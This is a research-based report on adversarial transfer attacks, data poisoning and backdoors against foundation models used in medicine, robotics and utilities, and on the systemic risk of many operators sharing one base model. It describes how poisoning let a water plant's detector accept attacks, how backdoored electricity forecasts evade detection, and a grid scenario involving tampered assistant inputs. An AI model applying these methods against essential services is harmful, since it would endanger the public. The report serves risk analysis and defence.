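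Arakelyan and colleagues also tried an attack that needs no stand-in. It alters an image to move the backbone's representation of it away from the original, and it did better than nearly all the attacks that used stand-ins. In a test with one backbone, having its weights helped an attacker about as much as knowing every detail of the victim's training without having the weights.

The study also reports that this attack beats a strong "black-box" method, which relies only on sending queries to the victim. That comparison is weak because the black-box method got ten queries per image, while by the study's own review, such methods usually need between 1,000 and 100,000.

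### Tests in medicine and robotics

More recent tests show that attacks can also cross between models with different bases. Pathology laboratories have begun to use base models that analyse images of tissue. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, used one of these models, UNI2-h, to make a faint noise pattern, which they added to images the model had never processed. UNI2-h's accuracy at sorting tissue into nine classes fell to 12.27%, close to the roughly 11% expected from guessing. The same pattern lowered the accuracy of Virchow2 from 97.23% to 25.52%, and that of Prov-GigaPath from 96.42% to 48.69%, although the researchers had used neither to make it.

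In *RefCloth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (November 2026) tested an attack on current models that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. They designed a patterned tablecloth using one open model, then laid it under the objects in simulated tasks performed by two others, π0 and π0.5. The pattern stayed the same in all 40 tasks, and the attacker did not touch the cameras, the objects or the models.

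| Robot model | Tasks completed with a plain cloth | With random patterns of similar strength | With the designed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 75.75% | 56.00% | 13.25% |
| π0.5 | 92.75% | 86.42% | 49.00% |

The random patterns did far less harm, so most of the damage came from the attack pattern's design and not from the distraction of a pattern on the table. Sometimes the robot put the wrong object in the basket, such as a milk carton instead of ketchup. These tests took place in simulation and measured transfer from one robot model to others, not from a base model to systems derived from it.

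### Similar models share weaknesses

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation for transfer between models that share no weights. Imagine two networks that give the same answer to every input but use different internal representations, the second being a rotated version of the first. An altered input then causes exactly the same error in both. If the attacker could reach inside and alter the representation directly, however, the same alteration would probably do little to the second network. For a random rotation, the typical size of its effect there, as a fraction of its effect on the first network, is roughly

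$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

where $H$ is the length of the representation. For a representation of 768 numbers, a common size, that is about 3%, and it is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

Gupta and colleagues tested this with ten image classifiers of the same design, each trained from different random starting weights. Attacks that altered the input worked nearly as well on classifiers the attacker hadn't used as on those the attacker had. Attacks that altered the inner layers mostly failed on classifiers the attacker hadn't used, with some exceptions at the first layer.

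Attackers alter inputs, and the same adversarial example can fool separately trained models because they have learned similar tasks. Attacks transfer more easily when the models share a base, because their representations start out aligned. An attacker can craft an input that the public encoder maps to a chosen representation and expect the derived encoder to map it close by, even without knowing what the derived system does.

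The same general pattern holds for language models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models (380 pairs, counting each direction). They gave every model the same 10,000 ordinary prompts and measured how closely each pair agreed on which prompts had similar internal representations. The more similar two models were by this measure, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so a low similarity score does not mean a system is safe.

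### What weakens a transfer attack

Heavy fine-tuning often weakens the attack, as the bound suggests. In the EEG experiments, the attack lowered balanced accuracy by 31.78 points on average when the private system used the public encoder unchanged, and by 14.02 points when all the weights had been retrained. The next table gives the results for seizure detection in patients whose recordings were not in the system's training data.

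| Public encoder | Encoder left unchanged: before and after attack | All weights retrained: before and after attack |
|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | 55.64% → 31.15% | 58.95% → 48.69% |
| Neuro-GPT | 65.36% → 7.21% | 68.46% → 62.86% |
| CBraMod | 54.00% → 33.78% | 58.80% → 53.16% |

Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%, so some of these detectors were poor even before the attack. The best detector in the study had all its weights retrained on other recordings from the same patients, but the attack still reduced its balanced accuracy from 85.51% to 63.40%.

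Zheng and colleagues found much less benefit from retraining the whole model, perhaps partly because their attack was more thorough. It refined each image in up to 20 steps, while Cong and colleagues altered each recording in a single step. A utility therefore can't assume it is protected just because fine-tuning changed many of the model's weights.

A different architecture usually weakens transfer too, but not always. The noise pattern made on UNI2-h did less damage to the other two pathology models than to UNI2-h. In the CLIP experiments, however, two of the region-labelling models did slightly worse on attack pictures made with an encoder of a different architecture than on those made with one like their own.

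Operators can also filter inputs. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, combine two public encoders trained by different methods with a third that the operator trains on clean local data. Only the two public encoders get extra training on adversarial examples. The third tends to be more confident on ordinary inputs and the other two on altered ones, so the system can use the difference to choose an answer and to flag suspicious inputs. But a filter that catches known attacks may fail against an attacker who designs around it. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A filter that only removes faint noise would also do little about a patterned cloth, because the pattern is physically in the scene.

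The extra training, called adversarial training, also helps without the filter. When Zheng and colleagues started from a public model that had already been trained this way, their attack success rate fell below 30% with full fine-tuning and below 45% with LoRA. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) proves, for a simplified model of the data, that a downstream system can inherit this resistance even if its own training is ordinary. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (November 2026) found that a defence learned on one set of robot tasks also helped models specialised for other tasks. With both cameras under attack, the task success rate rose from 22.2% to 87.2% on one set of tasks and from 10.0% to 68.6% on another.

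Adversarial training can lower a model's accuracy when it isn't under attack. Lei, Yang and Zhang cite an earlier method that raised accuracy under attack from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. They designed their own system to avoid this loss. Adversarial training can also fail against attacks the model wasn't trained to resist. Zheng and colleagues trained three models to resist an older attack that adds one fixed pattern to every image. Against their new attack, two of the three were right only about a quarter of the time.

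### Should the base model be secret?

Arakelyan and colleagues call public backbones "a critical security concern" and want stricter practices for sharing them. An attacker without the weights has to send the operator's system many queries, which somebody may notice, or build the attack on another model and hope that it transfers. Arakelyan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici that found it nearly impossible to predict whether a particular adversarial example will work on an unseen model. A high average success rate therefore gives little assurance to an attacker who gets only one attempt.

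However, keeping the fine-tuned model private doesn't achieve this, because the EEG attacks needed neither the private weights nor any queries. The operator would have to use a base model whose weights nobody has published, or use a public one without saying which. The second option is easy but weak, since an attacker can build one attack on several likely candidates. When Wang and colleagues did this with pathology models, using more models made the attack work more evenly on other models, though it became less severe for each model used to build it. If the secret leaks, changing the base model also takes a lot of work, because the utility would have to fine-tune and test its crack detector again.

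With an open model, defenders can use the same methods as attackers. The utility could attack its crack detector through the public encoder before relying on the detector. It could also compare several encoders first, using a score from Nern and colleagues that measures how far small alterations shift an encoder's representations. The score requires the encoder's weights but no labelled data. The defence by Lei, Yang and Zhang also requires full access to the encoders. With a closed model, the utility would depend on the vendor to do this work and to look for planted backdoors.

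Publishing a model's weights improves security only if someone tests and hardens the model, and attackers can start work as soon as the weights are public. Still, the evidence favours treating secrecy as an extra obstacle rather than the main defence. Attacks built on unrelated public models did serious damage in both the pathology and the robot experiments, so a system with a secret base model needs the same tests as one with a public base model. Attackers also have more incentive when many operators build on one public model, because they can use the same work against all of them.

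## When does a shared weakness become a systemic risk?

If one attack works against many operators, they may all fail in the same week, which is much harder to cope with than the same number of failures spread over years. After an ordinary breakdown, a utility can borrow engineers and equipment from its neighbours, but it can't if they are dealing with the same failure.

Systemic risk is the risk of harm to a whole service or several services, not only to one provider. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition from the EU's AI Act, under which a systemic risk threatens aspects of society such as public health or safety, and its harms can spread rapidly "across the value chain". A shared weakness becomes a systemic risk when it can cause a common-mode failure (several systems failing together because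 they share a cause) that is too large for everyone else to absorb.

### A hundred operators

Suppose 100 operators each have a 1% chance per year that an attacker compromises the AI system they rely on. If the causes are independent, the number compromised in a year, $K$, follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of ten or more is

$$P(K \ge 10) = \sum_{k=10}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.01^k \, 0.99^{100-k} \approx 0.000000076$$

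or about 1 in 13 million. Now suppose that all 100 depend on one flawed model, and that each year there is a 1% chance of an attack that compromises every one of them. The chance of ten or more is then 1%, about 130,000 times higher. The expected number of compromised operators is one per year in both cases.

| Arrangement | Expected number per year | Chance of at least one | Chance of 10 or more | Chance of 50 or more |
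|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent models | 1 | 63% | 1 in 13 million | practically zero |
| 10 models, 10 operators each | 1 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 1 in 41 million |
| 2 models, 50 operators each | 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 model | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

With a single model, no incident occurs in 99 years out of 100. The chance of going 20 years without an incident would be 82%, so a clean record over that period is weak evidence that the arrangement is safe.

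In the second row, the operators are split among ten models. This makes it more likely that at least ten operators fail together than if they all used one model, but almost impossible that at least 50 do. Ten models are therefore the better choice if the country could cope with ten compromised operators but not with 100, and the worse choice if ten would be a disaster.

Real operators share a weakness only in part. If a tenth of each operator's risk comes from a common model and the rest from causes specific to that operator, the chance of ten or more failures is still about 0.1%. Alternatively, suppose an attack on the common model occurs in 1% of years but succeeds at only one operator in five, because fine-tuning or local safeguards stop it at the others. It then compromises 20 of the 100 operators on average and nearly always at least ten, so the yearly chance of ten or more failures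 stays very close to 1%. If the attack succeeds at only 7% of operators, that chance falls to about 0.16%.

An auditor who examined the operators one at a time would find the same 1% risk at each, under every arrangement in the table. Similarly, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that each of a bank's AI agents may look acceptable alone while a fleet of agents on one foundation model exceeds the risk the bank can tolerate.

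### From one operating system to one algorithm

Security specialists first had this debate about ordinary software. In *CyberInsecurity*, a report for a computer industry association, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products was itself a security risk. They warned that critical infrastructure could be "disrupted in a single blow" unless society became less dependent on one operating system (quoted in *The Cost of Principle*, 2003). They called this dependence a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which a single disease can destroy.

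Geer lost his job at the security company @Stake after the report came out. Three years later, eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported that Microsoft would add "code-scrambling diversity" to Windows Vista to make it more resilient to viruses and worms, and that Geer felt vindicated. The change was a compromise between the two positions, since everyone kept the same product but the copies differed in ways that could hinder an attacker. Fine-tuning also makes copies of a base model differ, but nobody designed it for this purpose, and many weaknesses remain afterward.

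*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) applies the idea to decisions made by algorithms and shows that a monoculture can do harm without an attack or other shock. In the paper's model, two firms hire from the same applicants, one after the other in random order, and each hires one person. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own staff or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas an independent ranking might have found somebody better. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, each firm does best to use the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would be better off on average if neither used it.

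The theorem doesn't apply directly to utilities, because they don't compete for the same alarms, but they face a similar conflict between private and common interest. Each utility has good reason to pick the most capable base model, and none bears the extra harm that results when all the others pick it too.

Bommasani and colleagues (2022) asked whether monoculture makes different institutions fail the same people. Their component-sharing hypothesis, as described in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), is that models built from the same components are more likely to have correlated outputs. If it is right, an operator could learn something about shared risk just by comparing component lists.

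### How many systems share a base model?

The best public data comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. One of its measures is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the developers' shares of downloads, which equals the chance that two randomly chosen downloads come from the same developer. If each model in the table above counted as a separate developer, the index for the four arrangements would be 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

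Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Concentration then fell steeply as volunteers and small groups began to publish adapted models, but it started to rise again in 2025. In the last year of the data, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14% of downloads.

In its summer 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, 2.6 times the total for Meta's models, and 82,506 derived from Google's. Developers were adding about 200 Qwen derivatives a day. Qwen derivatives still make up less than 8% of the site's public models, which already numbered more than 2 million in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026).

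Many of these models are several steps removed from their base. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on the site. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, and several lineages reached nearly 40 generations. A parent model's description is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derived models have descriptions that mention automatic generation. Laufer and colleagues could count only the relationships that developers had recorded, so the true families are probably larger.

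None of this shows which models infrastructure operators use. Downloads are a rough proxy for use, and they leave out closed models, which account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue according to work that Longpre and colleagues cite. *The Invisible Backbone*, a 2026 report by the US advocacy group ARI, says that only a handful of providers build the foundation models that other sectors depend on. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many utilities use each model.

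Some operators may not know what is in their own AI supply chains. In a survey for *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 78% of participants (about 14 people) said their organisation had a limited or partial view of its AI supply chain. The survey had only 18 respondents, from 13 organisations.

### Would a different supplier fail differently?

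A utility that chooses a different model from its neighbours may still share their weaknesses. Kim and colleagues measured how often language models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard (71 models) and 42% of the time on the larger one (349 models). If they had guessed at random among the wrong answers, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time, respectively.

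Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller. Models with the same architecture also agreed more often. Accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when their companies and architectures differed. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, so an operator who bought one as a backup for the other would have gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

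Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are plausible enough that even unrelated models would choose them. Exam mistakes also differ from mistakes that an attacker provokes. But studies of other tasks also suggest that models tend to fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes tests by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict, and a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

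*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studied language-model agents in financial markets. Two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. If this holds for other tasks, buying from more suppliers will help less as models improve.

### Three ways for a failure to spread

A shared base model, a shared vendor and a physical connection can each turn one failure into many, and they require different defences.

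A base model can pass the same flaw to many systems, but the flaw has no effect on a system until it receives the right input. If that input, or trigger, is rare, an attacker has to deliver it to each operator separately, which takes time and may give later victims some warning. An attacker would not have to deliver a trigger that already appears in ordinary inputs. Distillation can also spread weaknesses between models that share no weights. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that developers often fine-tune open models on the output of a few leading ones.

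When customers share a vendor or update channel, an attacker has to break into only one company. The vendor's own system then delivers the bad update to every customer, even if their products use different base models. The 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds worked this way and reached thousands of networks. Open models have such channels too. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that repackage other developers' models, for instance by compressing them to run on smaller machines, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. A compromise at one of these groups could affect many models whose original developers had done nothing wrong.

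*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which takes an insurer's point of view, notes that providers run several model families with different failure modes, and that most application developers keep a backup with another provider. This is good protection against outages, but much less so against a service that stays up and gives wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch.

Failures can also spread through physical links between operators that share no software. Water pumps and hospitals depend on electricity, and power stations may depend on water. Suppose that in the independent case above, one of the 100 operators runs a power line that supplies nine of the others. The 1% chance that an attacker shuts down that operator is then also a 1% chance that all ten services stop. Generators and stored water would reduce this dependence, but replacing every operator's AI model would not.

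### A scenario on the power grid

These paths can combine. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Australian science agency CSIRO, illustrates this with a hypothetical scenario. A company that operates high-voltage power lines uses a vendor's AI assistant to triage incidents, plan maintenance and support decisions. The assistant consults engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and vendor advisories.

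During a stressful period on the grid, an attacker tampers with one of these sources or with an update to the model. The assistant then recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks consistent with procedure. A tired operator who is short of time and overloaded with alerts accepts it. The action changes protection settings or the assumptions used to dispatch power, which puts more strain on neighbouring systems. Meanwhile, other automated tools reuse the wrong information, so engineers take longer to find the cause.

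The scenario involves only one company's assistant, and the harm spreads mainly through shared information and the grid. If neighbouring companies used the same assistant and received the same update, the scenario would also involve a common-mode AI failure. Tampering with a manual would be prompt injection rather than poisoning. The attack depends on a person accepting the recommendation, so a second check by someone not using the assistant could stop it.

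Thapa and colleagues use the example to explain why they sort risks by mechanism rather than by type of attack. Their framework has five parts: new capabilities for attackers and defenders, ways into the data and models, spread between systems, loss of human control, and the ability of organisations to respond. They assigned each of their 226 sources to one or more of these parts.

| Part of the framework | Sources |
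|---|---|
| New capabilities | 157 |
| Ways into data and models | 65 |
| Spread between systems | 23 |
| Human control | 40 |
| Ability to respond | 35 |

The counts measure how much has been written and can't show how often incidents occur. Any claim of systemic risk depends on spread between systems, but this is the part with the least literature. Thapa and colleagues say the evidence on it is sparse because such cascades are difficult to observe and validate.

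### The case for sharing a model

Raghavan helped to start the debate about algorithmic monoculture, but he has since argued with Hedden, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), that the common objections to it fail or are not decisive. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, for example, ten people will be left without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market. These findings are reassuring about hiring but have little bearing on sabotage, because nothing limits how many utilities an attacker can compromise in the way that the number of jobs limits how many candidates can lose out.

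Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that a single algorithm may make faults easier to detect and remove. A hundred operators with one model can pool their test results, and the developer has one model to correct. How quickly the correction reaches the operators depends on how they use the model. If it runs on the developer's computers, the developer can replace it for everyone at once, although an attacker inside the company could do the same. Operators with their own fine-tuned copies have to adapt the new version themselves, and they may not know that they are affected. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research that found dependencies between models to be "often implicit and poorly tracked".

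A large developer may also be much better at security than the many small ones that would replace it. Let $p$ be each operator's yearly chance of compromise with a model of its own, and $s$ the yearly chance that an attack on a shared model compromises all 100. Let $H_1$ be the harm when one operator fails alone, and $H_{100}$ the harm when all 100 fail together. Sharing does less harm on average if $s\,H_{100} < 100\,p\,H_1$, which is the same as

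$$\frac{H_{100}}{100\,H_1} < \frac{p}{s}$$

If the large developer reduces the risk from 1% to 0.1%, the right-hand side is 10. Sharing is then better unless 100 simultaneous failures do more than ten times as much harm as 100 separate ones. They probably don't if the tool summarises maintenance reports, but they might well if it advises the control rooms of a connected grid.

Operators also differ in their data and in what they let a model do. The earlier calculation suggests that differences in data make a mass failure unlikely only if they stop an attack at the great majority of operators. Strict permissions reduce the harm at each operator the attack reaches. For example, if a model can only make suggestions, control room staff have a chance to reject harmful ones.

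Diversity costs money, and each additional supplier needs vetting. It can even increase the risk, depending on how an operator combines the models. Suppose a utility uses three models, each with a 1% chance of compromise. If the system fails when any one of them is compromised, the risk of failure rises from 1% to about 3%. If the system acts only when at least two models agree, an attacker has to compromise two, and the risk falls to about 0.03%, assuming the models fail independently. The experiments on correlated errors suggest that the real benefit would be smaller.

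### What evidence would decide the question

Much of the disagreement is about quantities that researchers and regulators could measure. The most basic is how many operators depend on each base model, vendor and update channel. Without an inventory, nobody can say whether 100 utilities rely on three models or on 60.

Researchers would also need to know how many systems fail under the same attack. They could plant a harmless backdoor in a base model, have many teams adapt copies of it independently, and then try the trigger on every adapted model. An average success rate would not show how many systems are vulnerable, because 20% could mean that every system fails one time in five or that one system in five fails every time. For this reason, *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* proposes a score for a whole pool of models, with a low score indicating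 a high shared risk. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adds that an audit should check its measure of similarity against failures that matter in practice. For a utility, those failures include missed alarms and unsafe advice.

The argument that a shared model can be fixed once for everyone depends on how quickly downstream systems adopt the fix. A developer could measure this by publishing a corrected model and recording how many systems had adopted it after a week, a month and a year. If nearly all of them had switched within days, that would be a strong reason to share models. If half were still running the old version a year later, attackers would have a published description of the flaw and many systems to use it against.

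Finally, operators could hold a joint exercise in which they all switch off their AI tools at the same time and work by hand, to find out how many simultaneous failures they can absorb. This would measure the threshold that the 100-operator calculation had to assume. The exercise should include a trial in which the tools stay on and give wrong advice, since staff may take much longer to notice that than an outage.

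## What could happen to essential services, and has it happened?

Researchers have poisoned models that guard a water plant, forecast electricity demand and answer medical questions, but only in simulations and on recorded data. Documented real-world attacks have corrupted chatbots and filters or hidden malware in model files, but none cut off an essential service. The harm a poisoned model could do depends largely on how its output is used.

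### Systems that advise and systems that act

The utility's alarm sorter only provides information to an engineer, who decides what to do about each alarm, while a driverless car's sign recogniser sends its output straight to the controls. Many infrastructure systems fall between the two. A forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand doesn't directly control any equipment, but it often goes to a program that schedules generators and battery charging instead of to a person. Nobody may look closely at the forecast until it turns out to be wrong.

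| Service | What the model does | What uses the output | What a wrong output could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Forecasts demand and solar output | A scheduling program | Too little power ready, or money spent on too much |
| Electricity | Sets prices | Customers, who adjust their use | Higher peak demand |
| Water | Detects false sensor readings | Staff, through an alert | An overflowing tank or a damaged pump |
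| Transport | Recognises road signs | The car's controls | A missed stop sign |
| Health | Summarises notes, answers questions | A clinician | The wrong treatment |
| Any | Advises control room staff | The operator on duty | An unsafe switching action |

Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning*, reviewed attacks on the models that electricity grids use or might use. Their tasks include forecasting, detecting electricity theft from meter readings and classifying disturbances recorded by high-speed sensors. Gunn and colleagues studied automated pricing and found that poisoning could stop the pricing agent from learning, make it lose money or raise peak demand. Agah and colleagues found much less research on poisoning than on attacks on live inputs, which they attribute to a common assumption that training is secure.

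Some of these uses are well established. The US utility Xcel Energy saved $2.5 million by reducing its forecasting errors from 15.7% to 12.2%, according to *Rethinking Federated Learning* (Manzoor, Shabiar and colleagues, 2024). Clinical researchers often use public language models to extract information from health records or summarise notes, as *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes.

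The use of general-purpose assistants is harder to measure, because a count of approved systems would miss the tools that staff use without approval, for instance to troubleshoot equipment, write code or analyse an incident. Thapa and colleagues call this "shadow AI". They say that infrastructure operators are adopting generative AI and agents faster than they are developing ways to check them.

### Training a water plant's detector to accept an attack

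The NIST survey's example of a detector that learns to treat a corrupted sensor as normal comes from *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020). The experiment used recordings from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore, which log 51 sensor and equipment values every second. In the attacks studied, an attacker sends a false water level to the controller. If a full tank appears nearly empty, the controller keeps filling it until it overflows.

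Their detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a short sequence of readings and then tries to reconstruct it. Trained on normal operation, it reconstructs normal readings well and strange ones badly. If $y_{k,i}$ is the reading of sensor $i$ at moment $k$, and $\hat{y}_{k,i}$ is its reconstruction, the detector raises an alarm when

$$\min_{t-W \le k \le t} \; \max_i \; |\hat{y}_{k,i} - y_{k,i}| > \tau$$

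The detector raises an alarm only if the largest reconstruction error across the sensors stays above the threshold $\tau$ throughout a window of length $W$. Brief spikes don't trigger it, because the alarm is prevented if every sensor's error is at or below $\tau$ at any moment in the window. The usual threshold in the experiment was 0.2, a fifth of a sensor's normal range.

Kravchik and colleagues cite a study in which a detector trained on old data from this plant became useless on newer data. They therefore retrained their own detector regularly, but only on readings that had raised no alarm. To get past this filter, the attacker moved the false readings towards the planned attack in steps, each too small to raise an alarm, much like the drifting single-sensor example earlier.

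The researchers tried to conceal seven attacks on tank-level sensors in this way. One method moved the readings straight towards the target and took smaller steps whenever an alarm went off. The other calculated how each change would affect the retrained detector. Each poisoned sequence covered at least one full cycle of the plant's normal pattern.

| Length of sequence the detector models | Attacks concealed, direct method | Poisoned sequences needed | Attacks concealed, calculated method | Poisoned sequences needed |
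|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1 to 11 | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1 to 31 | 5 of 7 | 1 to 9 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4 to 35 | 5 of 7 | 5 to 21 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5 to 39 | 4 of 7 | 9 to 11 |

Three of the seven attacks were tested at a stricter threshold of 0.1. For two of them, this was because they changed the reading so gradually that one or two poisoned sequences were enough to conceal them at a threshold of 0.2. The methods sometimes failed to conceal two attacks at each of the longer sequence lengths, and both were among the three tested at 0.1.

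The attacks needed a large amount of poisoned data compared with attacks on language models. In tests on artificial signals, the attacker often needed several times as much poisoned data as the original training set contained. Kravchik and colleagues conclude that the detectors have some inherent robustness, because a long attack gives staff more chances to notice it and natural changes in the plant more time to undo its effects.

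Simple precautions also helped. On this plant's data, the owner could lower the threshold to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Modelling longer sequences made poisoning harder and lowered the detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.824. Running two detectors with different sequence lengths worked better still. In one test on artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 poisoned sequences to deceive the first detector alone, 5 to deceive the second alone, and 62 to deceive both.

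The attacker in these tests knew everything about the detector, which Kravchik and colleagues justify by saying that states often carry out such attacks. Each test also modelled only three or four of the plant's 51 values. The biggest gap between the experiment and a real attack is that the tests used recorded data, not a working plant, so they couldn't capture how the plant would respond. In a working plant, the controller would receive the same false readings as the detector, so pumps and valves would respond to them for as long as the attack lasted, and other sensors might show that something was wrong.

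### Corrupting electricity forecasts

If a utility overestimates demand, it pays for power it doesn't need. Underestimating demand is more dangerous because too little generation may be ready, which raises the risk of a blackout.

An attacker could produce either error by changing the demand records that a forecasting model learns from. In *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, Luo, Hong and Fang (2018) altered such records at random and tested four common kinds of model, all of which gave unsatisfactory forecasts once the alterations were large. In *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*, Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022) built a model to resist the attack. They trained it on two years of hourly demand from a public forecasting competition and tested it on a third year. In the main test, they changed the demand figures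 for a random share of the training hours by varying amounts that averaged a 50% increase.

| Share of hours altered | Expected rise in average recorded demand | Forecast error, ordinary regression | Forecast error, resistant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5.22% | 5.38% |
| 40% | 20% | 17.41% | 5.27% |
| 50% | 25% | 22.66% | 5.60% |
| 60% | 30% | 27.36% | 5.81% |
| 70% | 35% | 32.52% | 9.58% |
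| 80% | 40% | 37.20% | 19.28% |
| 90% | 45% | 41.98% | 32.14% |

Ordinary regression fits the average, so its error rises almost in step with the second column. The resistant model first makes a rough fit and then gives each hour a weight according to how unusual its error is:

$$\beta_i = \exp\left(-\frac{|\gamma_i - \gamma|}{M}\right)$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the size of the rough fit's error for hour $i$, $\gamma$ is the median of these errors, and $M$ is their median distance from $\gamma$. An hour whose error is $5M$ from the median gets a weight of $e^{-5}$, or less than 1%, so it hardly affects the final model. The method fails when false hours greatly outnumber true ones, probably because the rough fit then follows the false ones.

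Lowering the records instead had a similar effect. When the records for 40% of hours were reduced by 30%, ordinary regression had an error of 13.36%, compared with 6.17% for the resistant model.

These attacks are very large. Altering 40% of two years of hourly records means changing about 7,000 of them, and anyone who compared the altered records with customers' bills or generators' output would find a discrepancy. The alterations were also random, so the experiment doesn't show how few records a skilled attacker would need to change.

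Tampering with a shared model takes less access. Manzoor and colleagues simulated ten participants who train one forecasting network together by exchanging updates, using demand data from a US grid operator. When one participant sent updates with some of the weights reversed, the average error rose from 1.4% to 92.2%. This is model poisoning, since the demand records stayed intact. When the participants made ten training passes over their own data between exchanges instead of one, and a tenth as many exchanges, the error fell to 4.3%. Even without that remedy, an operator would be unlikely to overlook forecasts that were wrong by 92% on average.

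### A forecast that fails on command

A backdoor would let an attacker keep the forecast accurate until they wanted it to be wrong. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, tested this on simulated local electricity networks with solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and car chargers. A pattern in the forecasting model's recent input readings triggered the backdoor, and the false forecast then went into a program that planned the network's operation for the next day.

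Earlier backdoors of this kind made the model output some simple pattern, and their designers judged success by how closely the forecast matched it. Chen and colleagues instead searched for the false forecast that would do the most damage to the plan. They found the hours when an error was most costly, then slightly adjusted data from real days when conditions had been bad for the network. The result looked physically plausible, whereas the older attacks sometimes produced forecasts that were easy to recognize as false, such as solar power at night.

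The researchers compared each plan with the best one possible for what actually happened. The figures are averages over four standard test networks.

| Planning task | Shortfall, clean model | Shortfall, triggered backdoor | Voltages out of range, clean model | Voltages out of range, triggered backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling voltage | 11.0% | 87.3% | 0.12% | 0.80% |
| Scheduling power at least cost | 1.3% | 18.5% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
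| Both, plus car charging | 3.1% | 27.8% | 0.14% | 0.48% |

In one case examined in detail, the backdoored model predicted too much solar power, so the batteries didn't charge enough beforehand. The network had to buy electricity at peak prices and, in the evening, reduce or interrupt car charging. The settings of the transformers and other voltage equipment didn't change. If the operator could limit car charging at any moment, the attack cost money but caused no failure. If it couldn't, the planning program found no workable solution.

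The backdoor was hard to detect. On clean inputs for one network, the poisoned model's mean squared error was 0.050, compared with 0.046 for an unpoisoned model. Two programs that detect anomalies in time series scored 0.504 and 0.505 on the poisoned data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same programs scored between 0.78 and 0.82 on an older attack that poisoned half of the training samples. Chen and colleagues criticise that share as too large to be stealthy, but they don't state the overall share they poisoned, so their result doesn't show how much access an attacker would need.

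The attacker also has to reach the data twice, once to poison the training data and again to insert the trigger. Chen and colleagues assume that separate vendors manage the data feeds or forecasting models of the many small generators on a network. A compromised vendor could then do both, but only for its own part of the network. This experiment comes closer to a usable weapon than the others on electricity, but it is a simulation with no staff watching the results.

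### False facts in medical models

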